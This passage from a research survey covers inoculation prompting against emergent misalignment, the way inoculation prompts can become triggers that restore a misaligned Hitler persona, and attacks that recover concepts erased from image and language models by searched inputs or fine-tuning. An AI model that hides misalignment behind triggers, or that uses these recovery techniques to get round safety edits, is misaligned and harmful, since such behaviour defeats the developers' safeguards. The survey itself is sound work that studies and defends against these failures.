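| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96% |

Inoculation separated the two traits better in one direction than in the other. Nearly every answer was in ordinary Spanish when capitals were blocked, but when Spanish was blocked, only 35% or 75% of answers were in capitalised English, depending on whether the prompt had two extra words.

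The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers to general questions after three kinds of narrow training, including training on insecure code. The models still learned the narrow task. For example, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code when prompted without the instruction.

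Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. This fits the training loss, which pushes up a correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.95, the push drops from 0.9 to 0.05.

Their experiments support this account. A similar instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code did not protect the model. In another test, they first taught Qwen that a persona called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice", and Bob continued to speak Spanish. When they skipped the first stage, Qwen had not learned that Alice speaks German, and Bob spoke German too.

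A second paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested inoculation on four other problems, including code written to pass only the visible tests. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four and largely preserved the skill that the training was meant to teach. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. The fifth case gave no meaningful correlation because a base model did not follow the instructions.

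Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In a test of whether models agree with a user's wrong answer, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues also found early signs that inoculation's protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of the six models more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when someone asked for it.

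### When the trait comes back

The instruction used for inoculation during training can become a trigger for the trained behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all to questions that asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions that used that format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never called themselves Hitler when there was no system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the instruction was restored.

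Other instructions also triggered the persona. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", it appeared 0% of the time in some of the nine models and 90% in others. It appeared at substantial rates even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only with instructions very close to the one used in training. How well inoculation confines a trait therefore depends heavily on the wording of the inoculation prompt.

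Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models. That training probably uses answers the model wrote itself, so they trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When they restored the inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of general questions, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

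Mixing in good data can hide misalignment in the same way. When insecure code made up 20% of GPT-4o's training data, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for each answer as a Python string. When the model was instead trained on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code, the rate with the same prompt was only 0.41%. Longer test prompts also substantially changed the results in *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, which attributes much of the disagreement about mixing in good data to prompt length.

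The prompts that bring a trait back seem to be those the model represents similarly to the training prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that activation similarity predicted a prompt's strength as a trigger better than text similarity did. Edits to a weight matrix likewise spread to overlapping keys.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested one possible repair, using a specially learned token in place of an ordinary instruction, but each of the three related cues it tested, such as "quarantine mode", still increased misalignment. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tried another, training an inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

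### How projected training can still score well

Projected safety training doesn't require a subspace that only safety uses. NSPO and AlphaSteer both work in the weak directions, the ones that ordinary prompts use least, whereas the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues measured is mostly between strong directions. A harmful prompt can share nearly all of the strong directions with a maths problem and still differ from it in the weak ones, and both methods require only that difference. Their good benchmark scores are therefore compatible with the measured overlap.

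The experiments by Turner and colleagues also suggest that such a constraint can keep a change narrow. With a penalty that kept behaviour on other subjects close to the original, training found a narrow change that ordinary training had not. But that change lasted only while the penalty was applied. Later fine-tuning of an NSPO model without the projector also removes its constraint, so its edit may not last either. The risk may be smaller if the new data is unrelated to safety, since Turner and colleagues continued training on the same bad advice after removing the penalty.

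The scores provide the weakest evidence about prompts that resemble the safety training data. A model trained on insecure code could seem normal until a user asked for a Python string. Similarly, a model trained to refuse could do well at maths but still treat an innocent question differently because it is worded like a harmful one. Of the two methods' scores, only AlphaSteer's on XSTest directly measure such cases.

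## Tests of what remains in the model after an edit

An edit can be too narrow to remove a concept from a model. If it changes only the model's response to the word "Snoopy", the model may still be able to draw him, and may do so when a request avoids the word. Researchers test for this by giving edited models inputs other than the concept's name, or by training the models further.

### Avoiding a concept and removing it

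*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt, so the concept's name no longer produces it, but the model can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the input. A prompt may still point towards the concept, but the model draws something close to it instead.

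Avoidance and removal roughly match the two factors in the distribution that guidance is meant to sample from, p(x) · p(y|x)^g. Avoidance changes p(y|x), the link between the name y and the image x. Removal lowers p(x), the unconditional prior, for images of the concept. An edit that kept the unconditional prior exactly fixed, which is the goal of All but One, could therefore achieve only avoidance.

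Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE, RECE and ESD-x change only cross-attention, while ESD-u changes the other layers. STEREO searches for inputs that bring an erased concept back and trains against them. The other two lower the concept's likelihood directly. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting images of the concept. Task Vector trains the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

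The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. The searched inputs are vectors or text that an automatic search found to bring the concept back. For the started pictures, the original model did the first 5 or 10 of 50 drawing steps and the edited model did the rest. The original model scored 78% when it drew the whole image.

| Method | Plain name | Searched vector | Searched text | Picture started, 5 steps | Picture started, 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
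|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven edits appear successful when the prompt uses the concept's plain name. When the prompt used a vector found by search instead, UCE's model drew the concept almost as often as the unedited model did, so the edit had mostly removed the link between the name and the concept. The model edited with gradient ascent still drew the concept only 0.6% of the time, but it drew unrelated concepts recognisably only about half the time.

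The methods rank differently on other kinds of input. RECE resisted text found by search about as well as gradient ascent did, yet it completed more of the partly generated pictures than ESD-u. STEREO and Task Vector were equally resistant to vectors found by search, but STEREO completed the concept more than three times as often as Task Vector when the original model had run ten steps.

Lu and colleagues also covered part of a picture of the concept and had each edited model fill the gap. The classifier scores were similar across methods (62% to 69%), probably because the classifier also scored the uncovered part. CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more informative. They were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u. By this measure, ESD-u removed more of the concept than either of the methods that lower its likelihood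 directly.

Some concepts came back without any search or visual hint. When Lu and colleagues added random noise during image generation and kept the best of several attempts, the concept appeared in 31% of images with ESD-x and 1% with STEREO. With standard samplers that use some randomness, it appeared in 13% to 21% of images for UCE and the two versions of ESD, although these figures may also count the best of several attempts. Testing only with a sampler that uses no randomness can therefore overstate how completely an edit removed a concept.

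The two mechanisms are the ends of a range, and Lu and colleagues say the division isn't absolute, though one further test supports it. As they made the edits stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to replace the concept with one consistent alternative, while ESD produced varied images that looked more like images generated without a prompt.

### Does recovery prove that the concept was still there?

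A vector found by search or a partly generated picture carries information about the concept, so the input might supply part of what the edit removed. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, studied recovery with a more controlled signal. They recorded how the original model's activations differ between matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They chose a few dozen learned features whose response to the concept had weakened after the edit, and added the original model's values for those features as the edited model generated an image, without changing the prompt or the edited weights.

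With this signal, cats reappeared in 76% of images from UCE's model and 72% from the model edited with SPEED, the null-space method. For SPEED's model, the rate was 100% for fire hydrants and 74% for nudity. Adding the same values to randomly chosen features usually brought back the concept in fewer than 10% of images, so an arbitrary disturbance wasn't enough. SPEED's algebra protects other concepts, but it evidently doesn't disable the parts of the network that draw a cat in response to a "cat" signal.

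Most styles and copyrighted characters did not return. Monet's style stayed at 0% with every method tested, and Pikachu reached 25% at most. Seurat's style was an exception, at 55% to 94%.

Shi and colleagues warn that the edited model may have built the concept from the signal they supplied. Some images that the detector counted contained only a texture or part of the object. They ran each test with two ways of choosing layers and reported the better result, which also makes recovery look somewhat easier. A failure to recover the concept is equally hard to interpret, because a different signal might have worked.

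The experiment shows that the edited network can still draw many of these objects when it receives a signal to do so. Whether that counts as remaining knowledge depends partly on how one defines knowledge. For safety, the practical issue is whether a user could provide such a signal. This one requires both the weights and the original model, and someone who has the original model can use it instead of the edited one.

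### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the methods that best resisted recovery did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The pattern comes from seven methods tested on a model from 2022. The seven aren't independent, since ESD-x and ESD-u share a training target and RECE extends UCE.

The damage to unrelated concepts that comes with resistance also varies a great deal between methods. ESD-u's model generated the erased concept from searched vectors less than half as often as UCE's did, and scored only 4.6 points lower on unrelated concepts. Task Vector resisted those vectors as well as STEREO did and scored 7.6 points higher on unrelated concepts. If better methods can achieve the same resistance with less damage, these results don't establish how little damage is possible.

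The limit that Wang and colleagues derived depends on strong assumptions, and their own experiments show the same wide variation between methods. They used prompts that suggest the target without naming it, such as a jockey at a racetrack for "horse". The unedited model drew the target for 59% of these prompts. After editing with STEREO, it drew the target for 3.5% but kept only 18% of its original accuracy on neighbouring concepts. With SLD, which leaves the weights unchanged and steers away from the target during generation, it drew the target for 0.5% and kept 59% of that accuracy, so blocking these prompts did not require as much damage as STEREO caused.

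Several papers from 2026 claim that their methods strike a better balance. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) make the boldest claim in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, which introduces a method called PARSE. For each entry in the text encoder's vocabulary, PARSE measures the difference c − u between the conditional and unconditional predictions. It marks an entry for erasure if the entry steers the model in much the same way as the target, and marks the rest to keep. PARSE removes from the first group's directions whatever lies in the span of the second, then projects the remaining directions out of the cross-attention values. It then searches for inputs that still bring the target back, and erases each one's direction if enough of it lies outside what PARSE has already erased or protected.

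The results below are for erasing "garbage truck" from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three columns give the percentage of images that showed a garbage truck, and FID is for images generated from everyday captions.

| Method | Plain name | Searched text | Searched vector | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.2 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 14.2 |
| ESD | 3.2 | 40.0 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 16.8 | 92.1 | 14.6 |
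| AdvUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.0 | 91.3 | 15.0 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 16.4 |
| PARSE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 14.4 |

PARSE resisted recovery slightly better than STEREO and hardly changed the FID, but the FID was measured on everyday captions, which are a poor test of collateral damage. Saha and colleagues also report better scores than rival methods on the concepts that PARSE itself selected for preservation, and show an edited model that still draws a tow truck. They did not run Wang and colleagues' test of neighbouring concepts.

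PARSE's list of entries to keep averages about 40,000, far more than the number of dimensions in the value vectors. If PARSE protected every direction those entries span, it would probably have nothing left to erase. A working version must protect only some of those directions, so the protection can't be exact for the whole list.

AdvUnlearn's row shows that resistance to one kind of attack may not extend to another. Its training against adversarial prompts cut recovery by searched text to 2%, but searched vectors still worked 91% of the time. *BARRIER* (2026) reports a similar gap for nudity, with 3% for searched text and 66% for searched vectors. PARSE and STEREO both search for vectors while erasing, so their good scores against searched vectors partly reflect training against the same kind of attack. *VisualErase* (2026) similarly criticises defences of this kind for still depending on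 prompts or text vectors associated with the concept, while newer attacks use images.

BARRIER itself does not use adversarial training. Searching for vectors brought nudity back in 14% of its images, and searching for text did so in 38%. Its FID rose from 14.1 to 16.6. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) claims a favourable balance, but reports that STEREO and another method, DUO, suppress recovery more strongly while significantly degrading other images. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports better preservation than older methods but slightly weaker resistance than ConceptPrune, which sets neurons associated with the target to zero. These papers suggest that the trade-off is shrinking, but none shows that it has disappeared.

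### Further training can undo an erasure

People who download an image model often fine-tune it to draw a particular pet, person or style. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether this fine-tuning accidentally restores an erased concept. They erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog.

With ESD, guns appeared in 2% of the images before this training and 24% after it. With UCE, the figure rose only from 8% to 10%. The success rate of searched prompts also rose, from 20% to 51% for ESD and from 36% to 48% for UCE. But for a second kind of searched prompt, the success rate against ESD fell from 47% to 24%.

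Li and colleagues propose SHACE, a method that erases the concept but leaves untouched the 30 attention heads whose outputs change least when people fine-tune the original model. They reason that later training tends to preserve these heads, so an erasure that depends on changing them is less likely to last. After the dog training, guns appeared in 6% of SHACE's images, compared with 34% when the method protected no heads.

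The choice of heads seems to matter less than the paper suggests. Protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, gave 4%. Protecting the stable heads helped mainly against searched prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. Most of that difference existed before the dog training, so it reflects more thorough erasure as well as more durable erasure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no weight edit, including SHACE, has a general guarantee against someone who trains the model on the erased concept itself.

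Unlearned knowledge returns in language models as well. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. They confirmed this for circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations for text on a dangerous topic and keep its other activations unchanged. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to make this safeguard ineffective.

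### Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

A developer can instead prevent the model from learning the material. This gives up the aim of leaving the general prior fixed, because the model learns a different distribution of text that excludes the target. The developer hopes that everything else the model learns will be unchanged.

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. The stricter version of their filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total, and the other version used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

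The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the dangerous material, but about as well on general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't give them the knowledge either.

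The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. However, no combination withstood fine-tuning and information in the prompt when they were used together. They also trained models on deliberately false documents about the topic, but this brought no clear benefit.

Filtering will miss some relevant documents. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to confine knowledge to chosen weights during training so that a developer can delete those weights afterwards. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, deleting these weights and then doing some retraining on virology raised the prediction error by 0.182 on text about biological threats and by 0.032 on general educational text.

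Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. They reserved one attention head and 64 feed-forward units in each layer of a small language model for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off during training, so the model learned to manage without them. Unlabelled articles could update all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. In a separate test on a bilingual model, unlabelled text in the language to be removed still mostly changed the reserved weights.

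The test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The model lost about as much general knowledge as it would have if trained with 5% less compute. At any given level of general performance, it knew less biology than a model trained on filtered data. It took 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology, compared with 50 after RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as much as the original training data contained, so an attacker would have to teach the subject almost from the beginning.

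Even a filter that dropped only biology articles made the model somewhat worse at predicting text on the related subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models are very small and that prediction error measures dangerous ability only indirectly. They found that less knowledge leaked outside the reserved weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but current systems are far larger. Both approaches require the developer to choose the target before training, so neither can fix a finished model.

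### Where a confined edit is enough

A confined edit can be enough when nobody is trying to get around it. A company that wants to keep its illustration tool from producing nudity by accident mostly needs protection against ordinary prompts, including ones that suggest nudity without naming it. It can accept that a determined expert could recover the concept, and it benefits from an edit that doesn't change other images.

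The same edit can also be one layer of protection for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Users there can't supply vectors or change activations, so UCE's 71% for searched vectors matters less than its 27% for searched text. The developer can also check prompts and outputs with separate filters. But the tests with partial images become relevant if users can upload pictures to complete or alter, and the results of Li and colleagues become relevant if users can fine-tune the model.

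Once the weights are public, the developer can't enforce any of those checks. An edit that only redirects a name then gives little protection against deliberate misuse, and for image models the unedited weights are often public already. For new releases, keeping the knowledge out during pretraining is more promising, provided the danger comes from what the model knows and not from what a user could look up and paste in.

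That last weakness can be useful for hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive material only when it serves trusted users. Selective gradient masking is another way to limit access, since a single training run yields one version with the reserved weights and one without them, and the developer can keep the first for vetted researchers.
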